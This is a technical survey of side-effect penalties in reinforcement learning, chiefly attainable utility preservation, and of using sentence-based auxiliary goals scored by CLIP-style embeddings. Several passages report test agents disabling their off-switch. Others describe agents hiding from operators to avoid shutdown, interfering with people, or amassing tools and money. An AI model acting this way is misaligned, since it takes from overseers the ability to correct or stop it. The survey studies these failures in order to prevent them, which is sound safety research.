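# Text-Described Goals from Pretrained Models in Side-Effect Penalties

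## Side-effect penalties, auxiliary goals and embeddings

A side-effect penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when the agent disturbs its surroundings. A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not call for and that people may mind. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an AI that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalize doing so. Nobody can list every such mishap in advance, so researchers have looked for a general measure of disturbance.

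One family of side-effect penalties measures disturbance using auxiliary goals, which are reward functions that the agent never has to pursue. Designers choose a set of these goals and penalize the agent for any action that changes how well it could achieve them. The goals have usually been random, or the output of a program that compressed unlabelled images of the environment. They could instead be sentences such as "the vase is intact", with a pretrained model judging how well each situation fits the sentence. This would combine a penalty from reinforcement learning with a similarity measure developed separately in work on images and text.

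### Attainable utility

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. At each time step the agent is in a state $s$, which describes its whole situation, and picks an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each step, and the agent tries to maximise the total. Later rewards count for less because a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

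The Q-value of an action is the discounted total the agent can expect if it takes that action now and afterwards acts as well as possible. When the reward depends only on the current state, the Q-value is

$$Q_R(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q_R(s',a')\big].$$

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses the term "attainable utility" for the best discounted total reward the agent could get for a given goal from a given situation, or $\max_a Q_R(s,a)$. This measures what the agent could do if it tried, so an agent that has no interest in vases still has an attainable utility for keeping one whole.

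*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that has to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. If the agent walks into the vase, the vase breaks, and no later action can mend it. As a worked example, suppose the auxiliary goal "vase intact" gives a reward of 1 in every state where the vase is whole and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.99.

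If the agent does nothing, the vase survives and the goal's reward can stay at 1 for every step, so the Q-value is $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 1/(1-0.99) = 100$. If the agent breaks the vase, the reward is 1 for the current step, in which the vase is still whole, and 0 after that, so the Q-value is 1. The gap between the two actions is 99.

All of that gap comes from future rewards, because a reward on the current state is the same whichever action the agent picks. Even an accurate score for the present scene therefore cannot produce the 99 on its own. For the same reason, a penalty built on goals of this kind vanishes when the discount factor is zero, as TurnTrout pointed out in the comments on *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, a forum post by TurnTrout and nealeratzlaff (2020).

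### The penalty in two forms

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, turned such gaps into a penalty and called the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. It needs an action that amounts to doing nothing, the no-op, written $\varnothing$. For each of $n$ auxiliary goals the agent compares the Q-value of the action it is considering with the Q-value of the no-op. The simpler version, from the 2020 paper, averages the absolute differences:

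$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the task and $\lambda$, which is zero or more, sets how heavily side effects weigh against it. The 2019 version divides the summed differences by a scale term, the total attainable utility under the no-op:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_{i} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

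With "vase intact" as the only auxiliary goal, the penalty for breaking the vase is $99\lambda$ in the averaged form and $0.99\lambda$ in the scaled form. A value of $\lambda$ that works in one form therefore won't necessarily work in the other.

The gap is divided by a scale term because the size of an auxiliary reward is arbitrary. Setting the reward for an intact vase to 10 instead of 1 doesn't change the best way to pursue that goal, but it multiplies the gap by ten. Dividing by the scale term cancels that factor. It also makes $\lambda$ easy to interpret, since an action that wipes out all attainable utility receives a penalty of exactly $\lambda$. In the small grid worlds of *Conservative Agency*, reaching the target ended the episode and, with it, the pursuit of every auxiliary goal, so the penalty reduced the task reward from 1 to $1-\lambda$. Agents with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished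 the task. The default $\lambda$ was 0.67.

Even after dividing by total attainable utility, the penalty still changes when a constant is added to the auxiliary reward. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 2 for an intact vase and 1 for a broken one. The preference and the gap of 99 are the same as before, but the Q-value of the no-op rises to 200, so the scaled penalty falls from $0.99\lambda$ to $0.495\lambda$. Turner and colleagues proved that neither stretching nor shifting the auxiliary reward affects the scaled reward when designers instead divide by the penalty for a mild reference action. The choice of divisor therefore matters when auxiliary rewards are built from scores that stay well above zero in bad situations.

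The number of goals also matters, because a goal can register a harm but add too little to the penalty to prevent it. *Conservative Agency* used 30 goals by default. Suppose 30 goals each have a value of 100 under the no-op, and only one concerns the vase. The scaled penalty for breaking it is then $99/3000$, or 0.033, times $\lambda$, which is 0.022 at $\lambda = 0.67$. If B lies just past the vase and reaching it gives a reward of 1, a two-step detour reduces the discounted reward by about 0.02 and a four-step detour by about 0.04. The agent would go round the vase in the first case and through it in the second. The averaged form has the same weakness, because including the 29 unaffected goals divides the penalty by 30.

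AUP penalizes damage much less when the agent can undo it. Turner and colleagues prove in the 2020 paper that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the attainable utility of any goal differs by at most $(1-\gamma^k)/(1-\gamma)$ between two states if the agent can get from each to the other within $k$ steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and two steps, the bound is 1.99. Nudging a chair that the agent could put back in two steps therefore incurs a penalty of at most about 2 on a goal for which breaking the vase incurs a penalty of 99. The chair's penalty is smaller because a capable agent could restore the chair, even though AUP has no explicit term for irreversibility.

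Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the AUP penalty's summed absolute differences and its comparison with a cautious default action, but replace the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions, such as a smaller language model's judgement. They criticise the original because it requires computing an optimal Q-function for every auxiliary goal, leaves $\lambda$ to be set by trial and error, and gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their version adjusts $\lambda$ during operation and drops the scale term. Scoring an action directly takes far less computation than learning what it makes attainable, but the scorer itself must then predict the action's consequences, which the Q-values capture in AUP.

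### Why doing nothing is the yardstick

The obvious baseline for comparison is the state of the world when the agent started, but the world also changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this problem with a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that must keep the world close to its starting state has a reason to take the dish away. In their experiments, agents with an attainable-utility penalty and this baseline did so.

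A second candidate is the world as it would have been had the agent never acted. With this choice, the agent is not penalized for what the customer does, but it can have an incentive to undo its own work. Suppose an agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt that would otherwise carry it to destruction. Without the agent the vase breaks, so every step with a whole vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore rescues the vase, collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

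At each step, AUP compares acting now with doing nothing now. Doing nothing therefore always has zero penalty, and the agent isn't penalized for changes that other people make. AUP penalizes a rescue only once, when it happens, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it.

This baseline also has faults, one of which is that it can miss delayed damage. Suppose the agent sets the vase on a belt that will drop it several steps later. Immediately afterwards, an agent that cared about the vase could still lift it off, so the attainable utility of "vase intact" remains 100 and the penalty is zero. At the last moment, the vase falls whether the agent walks on or stands still, so the two Q-values are equal and the agent is again not penalized, even though the vase breaks. Lifting it off at that last moment would incur a penalty of 99, because the no-op now leads to a broken vase.

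The remedy is a longer lookahead, in which the agent compares "act, then wait" with "wait" over several steps and measures attainable utility at the end of each branch. The planning agents in *Conservative Agency* did this up to the ninth time step, using a perfect model of the environment. Without such lookahead, AUP agents disabled their own off-switch in one test. The one-step comparison gave a penalty of 1 for doing so, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would have given $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 at a discount factor of 0.99.

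In some situations, doing nothing causes harm. A driver on a winding road who lets go of the wheel will crash. Krakovna and colleagues observe that if a side-effect penalty uses this crash as its baseline, the agent can spill coffee in the car without penalty, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but specifying it requires knowledge of roads.

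Because of the absolute value signs in the formula, the penalty counts gains in the agent's ability to achieve a goal as well as losses. Counting gains discourages the agent from evading shutdown. Suppose it predicts that its operators will switch it off if it does nothing. Hiding from them would raise its attainable utility for nearly every goal, compared with being switched off, so the formula heavily penalizes hiding. A penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding, and in the 2019 tests the variant that counted only losses did disable its off-switch.

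It can also make improvement expensive. Suppose the vase is already in pieces and the agent has a single chance to mend it, which is gone for good if it waits even one step. The Q-value of "vase intact" is then 0 under the no-op and 99 under mending, and the agent pays for a change that everyone would welcome. Krakovna and colleagues list this as a real drawback of penalizing gains. (The same case shows why the scaled form requires strictly positive rewards. With this single goal the scale term would be zero.)

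### Embeddings and similarity

One way to specify auxiliary goals is to describe them in sentences. Rewarding an agent when a sentence is true requires a way to compare the sentence with a situation, and embeddings provide one. An embedding is the list of numbers a trained model uses to represent an image or a text. Training gives inputs with similar meanings similar numbers. CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), made this practical for pictures and sentences together.

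CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, whose outputs have the same length. Radford and colleagues trained the pair contrastively, from scratch, on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts. In each round, the encoders process a batch of $N$ images and their $N$ texts, and an $N \times N$ table records the similarity of every image to every text. In the layout used by the survey *Generative Models* (2026), the true pairs lie on the diagonal and all other entries are mismatches. Training treats each row as a multiple-choice question about which text goes with an image, and each column as one about which image goes with a text. It adjusts both encoders to raise the diagonal entries and lower the rest. With batches of 32,768 pairs, the table has over a billion entries, of which 32,768 are true pairs.

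The entries are cosine similarities. For two embeddings $x$ and $y$,

$$\text{sim}(x,y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert},$$

where the dot product $x \cdot y$ multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length of $x$. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, seen as arrows: 1 if they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If the encoders first rescale every embedding to length 1, as CLIP's do, the dot product alone gives the same number.

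Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the sentence "an intact vase" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, and a picture of a room with the vase whole has the embedding (3, 4), which has length 5. Their dot product is $0.8 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 4 = 4.8$, and dividing by 5 gives a similarity score of 0.96. If a picture of the same room with the vase in pieces has the embedding (2, 0), which has length 2, its score is $1.6/2 = 0.80$. The intact vase correctly scores higher, but the broken vase's score is still high, which is plausible because a picture of a broken vase is still related to vases.

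Contrastive training does not specifically push that second score to zero. It adjusts the encoders so that the right text scores higher than the wrong ones in the batch. Adding the same amount to every entry in the table would leave CLIP's training objective unchanged, so a score of 0.80 does not mean that the description is 80 per cent true.

Later models are more general and somewhat better on this point. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that represents text, images, audio and video in one shared space, with 768 numbers per embedding. Its training still relies partly on a contrastive objective with cosine similarity, but adds terms that spread unrelated inputs apart and calibrate the scores' absolute level, so a fixed threshold is more meaningful than it would be with CLIP.

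### Sentences as auxiliary goals

A similarity score can be used directly as a reward. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP to score a camera image of each state against a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", and gave a simulated robot the score as its reward. The robot learned to kneel. The sentence described the robot's task, whereas the proposal for side effects uses the same kind of reward for goals the agent never carries out. Someone writes a set of sentences about things people want kept as they are, a pretrained model scores each state against each sentence, and the Q-values of these text goals are estimated and put into the AUP formula.

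Early papers on side effects contained parts of this idea. Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent might first learn to handle vases, clean and make widgets, then use the Q-functions from that training in a more ambitious task, so that it would be careful about vases, messes and equipment. Krakovna and colleagues noted that people care about some states much more than others, and proposed weights learned from human feedback. Neither group had an easy way to produce many such goals, but a pretrained model that accepts any sentence as a goal seems to offer one.

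Whether goals in human terms are worth the effort depends on coverage, the share of harms people care about that the penalty registers strongly enough to deter. Random goals already work surprisingly well, and in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, a single goal learned from unlabelled screens was enough to reduce side effects. However, a commenter on the forum post, adamShimi, worried that a learned summary of the scene would miss changes that are small in the image but enormous to people, such as the death of one person in a crowd. A goal written as a sentence can mention that person's safety explicitly, but it covers only what somebody thought to write down, and researchers first turned to general penalties because of that limitation.

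The other uncertainty is how the scoring model's errors affect the penalty. Suppose the reward in each state is its similarity score from the toy example, 0.96 with the vase whole and 0.80 with it in pieces. The Q-value is then 96 under the no-op and 80.16 after the break. The gap shrinks from 99 to 15.84, and the scaled penalty falls to a sixth of its earlier value, even though the model ranked the two pictures correctly. An overrated state, one that the model scores highly although the described goal is not met, can distort the penalty even more. If a photograph of the vase hangs in the next room and scores as well as the vase itself, an agent that breaks the vase could still collect nearly full reward for "vase intact" by going to look at the photograph, so the penalty for breaking it would nearly disappear.

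## What random and learned goals already protect

Random goals and a goal learned from unlabelled screens already prevent some damage. Text goals would have to protect more than these do, and comparing them requires an exact definition of protection.

### When a harm is covered

A penalty protects something only if it changes what the agent does. For any particular harm, compare the best plan that causes it with the best plan that avoids it, where "best" takes account of both task reward and penalty. Let $G$ be a plan's total discounted task reward and $P$ its total discounted penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$. The penalty covers the harm when

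$$\lambda\,(P_{\text{harm}} - P_{\text{safe}}) > G_{\text{harm}} - G_{\text{safe}}.$$

The harm has to change the attainable utility of some auxiliary goal enough to outweigh what the agent gains by causing it. Coverage is the share of the harms people care about that meet this condition.

What the penalty protects depends on the task as well as on the goals. In the vase example with 30 goals, the penalty prevented the breakage when the detour took two steps but not when it took four. Raising $\lambda$ prevents more harms, but it also increases the penalty on steps that the task requires. In SafeLife, agents with very high values of $\lambda$ stopped moving, so they did no damage but also made no progress on the task. A figure for prevented damage therefore means little without the task reward.

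### Random goals in grid worlds

In *Conservative Agency*, each auxiliary goal was a table of random rewards, one for each state of a level, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Such a goal might give 0.93 for standing in a corridor with a crate on the left and 0.12 for standing in the same spot with the crate one square further on.

Turner and colleagues tested these goals on five small levels, each with one possible harm. In the first, the agent can reach the target fastest by pushing a crate into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck, but a slightly longer path leaves the crate movable. In another, a person paces across the route and vanishes if the agent bumps into them. The remaining levels test whether the agent disables its off-switch, puts a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or blocks a pallet that is already moving. The agent earned 1 point for completing the task and lost 2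 points from its final score for causing the harm. It never saw this deduction during training.

An ordinary learning agent wedged the crate, hit the person and disabled the switch. An AUP agent that learned by trial and error, with 30 random goals, avoided the harm in every level except the off-switch level. About five goals were enough in the crate level, although Turner and colleagues wrote in a later forum post that consistent success required more than five.

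A penalty based on meaningless goals can still discourage an agent from wedging a crate. Suppose the agent can reach 40 states before the crate is wedged and only 10 afterwards, ignoring travel time. To pursue a random goal, the agent does best by going to the state with the highest number and staying there. The highest of $N$ such numbers averages $N/(N+1)$, so the best reward per step falls from about 0.976 to 0.909, or by 7 per cent. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, this gives a scaled penalty of about 0.046. A two-step detour lowers the discounted reward by only about 0.008 at the study's discount factor of 0.996, so going round the crate is worthwhile.

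A single random goal has a one-in-four chance of missing the loss, because its best state may be among the 10 that remain. With five goals, the chance that all five miss it is about one in a thousand. By the same arithmetic, uniformly random goals would probably be much weaker in large worlds. If a harm cuts the number of reachable states from a million to half a million, the best available reward falls by only about one part in a million.

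The off-switch failure came from the one-step comparison, which can miss delayed effects. In that level, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch. After a single no-op, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so both sides of the comparison end with a disabled switch and nearly equal attainable utilities.

Adding more random goals would not fix this, since nearly all of them reward staying on. A text goal such as "the off-switch works" could register the damage, but only if its reward kept counting after shutdown. In this level, shutdown ended the episode. Planning agents with a longer lookahead passed all five levels.

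These results are weaker evidence for random goals than they may seem, because the grid worlds tested the form of the penalty more severely than the choice of goals. The same study tested relative reachability, the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues had proposed for losing access to states. It passed the levels with the crate, the person and the pallet. Turner and colleagues attributed its two failures to its baseline and to its counting only losses. They expected it to pass every level if it used AUP's baseline and, like AUP, counted gains as well.

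### One learned goal in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test, set on a grid of cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. An agent walks through the grid, adding and removing cells. Depending on the level, it earns reward for building patterns in marked areas or for clearing red cells. Fragile green patterns often lie in its way, and the task reward does not depend on them.

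The side-effect score compares where the green cells are at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had never acted. It measures how much shifting, adding and removing of cells it would take to turn one arrangement into the other, so a perfect score is zero. Wainwright and Eckersley insist that researchers use this score only for testing. Training on it would give the agent a list of harms, which designers of real systems do not have.

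Random tables were impractical here because a level has billions of states, and learning a Q-function for such a table would take far too much experience. Turner and colleagues instead learned a goal from the screen. They saved images of the screen while the agent acted at random for 100,000 steps. They then trained an autoencoder on these images, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. The code was a single number, which they used as the auxiliary reward.

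The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for this reward. For the final 3.9 million steps it trained on the task with the AUP penalty, while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The main baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. Turner and colleagues also tried a variant of AUP whose auxiliary reward was a random weighted sum of coarse pixels. Another comparison used a crude penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value.

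| Task | AUP's side effects compared with PPO's | AUP's task reward | AUP with a random pixel sum | Penalty on any changed cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells (append-still-easy) | 27.8% | Higher than PPO's | More side effects than AUP | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Clear red cells (prune-still-easy) | About 75% | Similar to PPO's | Same side effects as PPO | Far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
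| Build patterns, more green cells (append-still) | 63% | Lower than PPO's | Slightly worse than AUP | Fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build patterns amid random growth (append-spawn) | 39% | 111% of PPO's | Conflicting accounts | Usually no reward at all |

Turner and colleagues write that the random pixel sum did extremely poorly on append-spawn, but also that it matched AUP's reward and removed 48 per cent of PPO's side effects. In their discussion, they count it as a success on that task.

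AUP's most impressive result is on append-spawn, where cells keep appearing at random. AUP more than halved the damage and earned extra reward, whereas the crude penalty on any change cannot separate the agent's effects from the random ones. On the three static tasks, the crude penalty already tracks damage to green cells well, and it matched or beat AUP on safety. AUP's advantage on those tasks was that agents could move things and put them back with little penalty. Tests of a new kind of auxiliary goal should therefore compare it with both the crude penalty and AUP.

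The exact percentages deserve some caution. Turner and colleagues tested agents on the same sets of eight levels used for training. They tuned their settings only on append-still-easy, the task with the largest reduction. In a separate set of runs on that task, the same default settings left just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 27.8 per cent, while keeping 98 per cent of its reward. Results also varied considerably between sets of levels. One NeurIPS reviewer recommended reading the work as a proof of concept that AUP can scale, not as a thorough comparison with competing methods.

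Longer codes and larger sets of auxiliary goals did not help in most settings. Turner and colleagues tried codes of 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers, and sets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 goals. Longer codes usually came with more side effects, and the larger sets did poorly, although extra goals had helped in the grid worlds. These results might seem to count against text goals, since a list of sentences is also a large set of goals.

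However, the longer codes also produced rewards that were harder to learn. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that this makes it impossible to separate the effect of a richer code from the effect of bad Q-values. As an exception, when every episode took place in a new level, a code of 16 numbers significantly reduced side effects without reducing reward. With a single number, the reward fell as the number of levels grew, and Turner and colleagues speculate that one number cannot properly encode so many levels. Richer goals may still be useful in varied surroundings if the agent can learn their values accurately, which takes a lot of computation when each goal needs its own Q-function.

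### Why one goal might stand in for many

Turner and colleagues suggest that these results occur because attainable utility is correlated across goals, so an action that makes one goal harder to achieve usually does the same to many others. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner gave the examples of dying, which ends every goal, and a speed boost, which helps with most of them. Turner added that in 2019 there was no formal account of why random goals worked. In the SafeLife paper, the researchers still only "suspect" this correlation, and none of their experiments measures it directly.

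*Attainable Utility Preservation*, a forum post on both sets of experiments, treats the number of goals AUP needed as strong evidence that it does something other than preserve access to states. The crate level has dozens of states and needed about five goals, while SafeLife has billions and needed one. Each random goal favours a few states, so a large enough set would reveal when the agent loses access to part of the world. If AUP worked by this kind of sampling, designers should need many more goals as the world grows. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the SafeLife goal was a learned summary of the screen and not a random table.

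The correlation is not strong enough for just any goal to work. The random pixel sum achieved little on most tasks. A NeurIPS reviewer suggested using the task's own reward as the auxiliary goal, and when the researchers tried it, the agent caused about as many side effects as plain PPO. Breaking green patterns did little to change the agent's ability to earn task reward, so it incurred little penalty. The choice of goal therefore matters, even though the successful goal contained no information specific to green cells.

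*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), which is also a chapter of Turner's thesis, contains a more direct test. An agent acts for ten steps in a grid world and then learns its true goal. Its score combines the reward it has collected for that goal with the utility it can still attain. Turner reports in the thesis that the AUP agent beat an ordinary agent on 78 per cent of 1,000 new random goals in the crate level. In the level with the pacing person, it won on only 49 per cent, with a median difference of almost zero. Turner could not explain why the results differed between the two levels.

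Yet AUP did avoid the person. In that level, the AUP agent scored 495 points more than the ordinary agent under the goal the designers wanted, which was to reach the target without harm, and only 20 points less under the opposite goal. This is possibly because AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. If removing the person helps half of the random goals and hurts the other half, the absolute changes in value still add up. AUP can then penalize a harm even when the goals' values do not rise and fall together, so its success at avoiding side effects is weaker evidence for the correlation than it seems.

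Part of the SafeLife result may also have come from better learning. AUP earned more reward than PPO on two tasks, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide training in a useful way. On append-spawn, AUP's episodes were 67 per cent as long as PPO's, which gave the agent less time to break anything. Shorter episodes can't explain the whole result, though, because on append-still AUP's episodes were longer than PPO's, about 780 steps against 472, and AUP still caused only 63 per cent as much damage as PPO.

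The evidence supports a modest version of the hypothesis. Large, lasting damage often changes how well the agent can achieve many goals, so penalties based on some uninformative goals will detect it. How often this happens depends on the environment and the goal.

### Small harms, distant harms and green cells

In the comments on the forum post by Turner and colleagues, Adam Shimi worried that the autoencoder would probably drop small but important changes, leaving the Q-values almost equal and the penalty tiny.

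This is plausible because the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the whole image, so a one-number code has to capture whatever varies most across the screen. In SafeLife, the program also averaged neighbouring pixels and reduced colours to brightness before encoding the image. The encoder therefore received green cells, the only things the side-effect score counts, as patches of a certain brightness.

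Q-values can partly make up for this, because they include later consequences. Removing one cell in the Game of Life may break up a whole pattern a few steps later, and even a coarse encoder can detect that. Shimi's objection is strongest when a change stays small. One death in a crowd, for example, may never alter the scene much, however far ahead the agent looks. SafeLife is a lenient test of this weakness because small changes there can grow into large ones.

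Turner replied that smaller changes should generally be harder to detect, but that it was hard to predict what else the autoencoder would miss. Distance seemed like a bigger problem to Turner. If a free-ranging robot has a large effect on something a mile away, the effect may not change any auxiliary value, in which case the robot would receive no penalty. A 2021 addition to *Attainable Utility Preservation* likewise states that AUP should work best for a robot that physically handles nearby objects, and that effects across the world are harder to handle.

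Discounting contributes to this. The SafeLife agents used a discount factor of 0.97, so a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 5 per cent of an immediate one. Damage that would affect the agent's goals only after a long journey therefore produces a very small penalty. A text goal can name the distant object, but its Q-values would shrink in the same way unless the scoring model could observe the object from the agent's position.

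Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, also objected in the interview that a broken vase is bad because its owner can no longer use it, whereas AUP measures what the robot can no longer do. Turner replied that the robot's abilities are much easier to specify. If people can still correct the robot, its remaining ability to do the right thing also limits how much they can lose. That argument holds only if the robot's ability tracks what people value, and Turner acknowledged that it doesn't always.

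Neither set of experiments estimates how many of the things people care about would be protected. The grid worlds contain five harms, which the researchers chose in advance and placed in separate levels. SafeLife's safety score counts only green cells, so the 39 per cent of damage that remained on append-spawn does not include damage to anything else.

### Later work

No one seems to have independently replicated the SafeLife result. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also reports side effects in SafeLife, and it applies a stricter standard by testing agents on levels they did not train on. But it trains a separate "safety agent" on side-effect information supplied by SafeLife. AUP doesn't use that information, so a good result for SARL would not confirm that an uninformative goal is enough. The 2026 method by Overman and Bayati doesn't settle the question either, because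 it doesn't use auxiliary Q-values.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the original idea. It uses grid worlds based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. The agent earns reward for reaching a target quickly, and smashing vats can shorten the route. A side-effect penalty, calculated from Q-values for random rewards, discourages the agent from smashing them.

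Random goals protected vats in a new setting. In the simplest level, 4 per cent of vats survived without the penalty and 99.5 per cent with it. In a level with a C-shaped layout, survival rose less, from 50 to 67 per cent.

When a person was trapped in the vat on the direct route, the ordinary agent freed them in 98.7 per cent of episodes, but only because it smashed the vat to take a shortcut. With the penalty, the agent avoided breaking the vat, so it rescued the person in only 0.3 per cent of episodes. The random goals discouraged the agent from breaking the vat but gave it no reason to value the person inside. Tong and colleagues raised the rescue rate to 99.8 per cent by adding a separate reward for improving the trapped person's situation, which the agent estimated from its own experience of getting stuck in vats.

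## Whether auxiliary goals should reflect human concerns

Goals that mention the person trapped in the vat seem like an obvious improvement on random ones. The general case for describing goals in human terms has four premises:

1. The penalty exists to protect the objective that people will later turn out to want.
2. The best auxiliary goals are therefore the candidates for that objective, each weighted by its probability.
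3. Random goals put much of their weight on things nobody wants.
4. Goals described in human terms put more of it on things people do want.

Two formal models, one by Turner and one from DeepMind, show what follows if a penalty is meant to protect a later objective.

### An objective announced late

Turner's test in which an agent learned its true goal after ten steps is a special case of a game between a human and an assistant. The human knows the true reward function. The assistant sees the whole state of the world but knows only how probable each candidate reward function is. At a random step $t$, the human announces the true one in full, and from then on the assistant pursues it as well as possible. Turner compares the assistant to a driver without a passenger, who should wait where many likely customers are easy to reach.

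Until the announcement, the assistant's behaviour cannot depend on which candidate is true. Its expected score therefore splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i\,\bar R(s_i)\;+\;\gamma^t\sum_R P(R)\,V^*_R(s_t)\Big].$$

Here $P(R)$ is the probability of candidate $R$, $\bar R(s)$ is the average reward of state $s$ over all candidates, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the attainable utility for $R$ from $s$. The left-hand part is the reward the assistant gets before it learns which candidate is correct, and the right-hand part is what it can still attain afterward. The formula weights each candidate by its probability. Suppose breaking a vase destroys 99 units of attainable utility if people turn out to want it whole. The expected loss is 9.9 if the chance of that is one in ten, and about 0.1 if it is one in a thousand.

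If the announcement has the same probability $p$ at every step, the assistant can treat the game as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Turner proves that it does best by maximizing the following reward, with the discount factor lowered from $\gamma$ to $(1-p)\gamma$:

$$\bar R(s_i)-\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_R P(R)\,\big(V^*_R(s^{\varnothing}_i)-V^*_R(s_i)\big).$$

The state $s^{\varnothing}_i$ is the one the world would have reached by step $i$ if the assistant had done nothing from the start. (In a world with chance events, the formula uses the average over such states.)

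This looks much like AUP, with the average reward in place of the task reward and the odds $p/(1-p)$ in place of $\lambda$. The odds are 1 when the announcement has an even chance of coming at each step and about 0.01 when the chance is one in a hundred, and they approach zero as $p$ does. The formula therefore gives a lighter penalty when correction will come later. Turner writes the opposite, that the odds grow without limit as $p$ approaches zero and so the penalty should be heavier.

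The model is also less similar to AUP than it appears. Its no-op term is the same whatever the assistant does, so removing it would not change the best behaviour, and the model does not support AUP's practice of comparing each action with inaction. The formula also lacks AUP's absolute value signs, so the assistant gains whenever it becomes better able to achieve a likely objective. It would mend a broken vase, but it would also collect tools, keys and money.

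A real agent might go further and avoid the people who could correct it. The model rules this out by assuming that nothing the assistant does affects the time of the announcement. Turner acknowledges the danger, and also says that the thesis does not derive any existing penalty as a solution to the game.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* concludes that side-effect penalties should be used when an agent can learn the true objective only after a delay. The theorem supports the narrower claim that such an agent should preserve its ability to pursue the likely objectives, in proportion to how likely they are. This is enough to justify the premise about weights, but not the rest of AUP.

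### Future tasks as auxiliary goals

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the thought that a broken vase matters because someone may later want to put flowers in it. In their model, one unknown task follows the current one and begins in whatever state the agent leaves behind. Each possible future task $i$ consists of reaching one particular goal state, for a reward of 1, so a task that would take $n$ steps is worth $\gamma^n$. The agent receives an extra reward proportional to

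$$\sum_i F(i)\,V^*_i(s),$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$. Krakovna and colleagues give every state the same probability of being the goal.

The choice of weights changes what the agent does. If all the weight is on the starting state, the extra reward is for reversibility, meaning the agent can still return to the start. In the crate level, the agent cannot restore the starting state whichever way it pushes, because it ends up on the other side of the crate. The reversibility reward is therefore always zero, and the agent wedges the crate in the corner. With equal weight on all states, the agent leaves the crate movable, because many possible tasks involve moving it.

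Even with better weights, the agent can have an incentive to interfere with other people, as in the sushi restaurant. Krakovna and colleagues show this with two states, A and B. The world moves irreversibly from A to B unless the agent holds it in A. Holding it in A keeps both states reachable, so the agent prefers to do that unless people are much more likely to want B. At a discount factor of 0.99, they have to be at least 100 times as likely to want B as A.

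To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary one that did nothing from the start. The agent earns the reward for a future task only once both agents have reached the goal. In a deterministic world, the value of each task is then the smaller of the two agents' values. If a customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the agent earns nothing for saving it. They prove that in a deterministic world, an agent with no current task can then do no better than do nothing.

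The proof does not extend to chance events. Suppose a customer has a 10 per cent chance of coming in to eat the sushi. If the customer comes, the agent should not take the dish away, and if nobody comes, it should not destroy the dish. Comparing with the average of the two cases blurs this distinction. Krakovna told the podcast AXRP that she had found no satisfactory way round this problem.

With exact values, the agent finished its tasks in four small levels without side effects or interference. It did worse when a neural network estimated the values of all the goals. In a level with three boxes, it averaged about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

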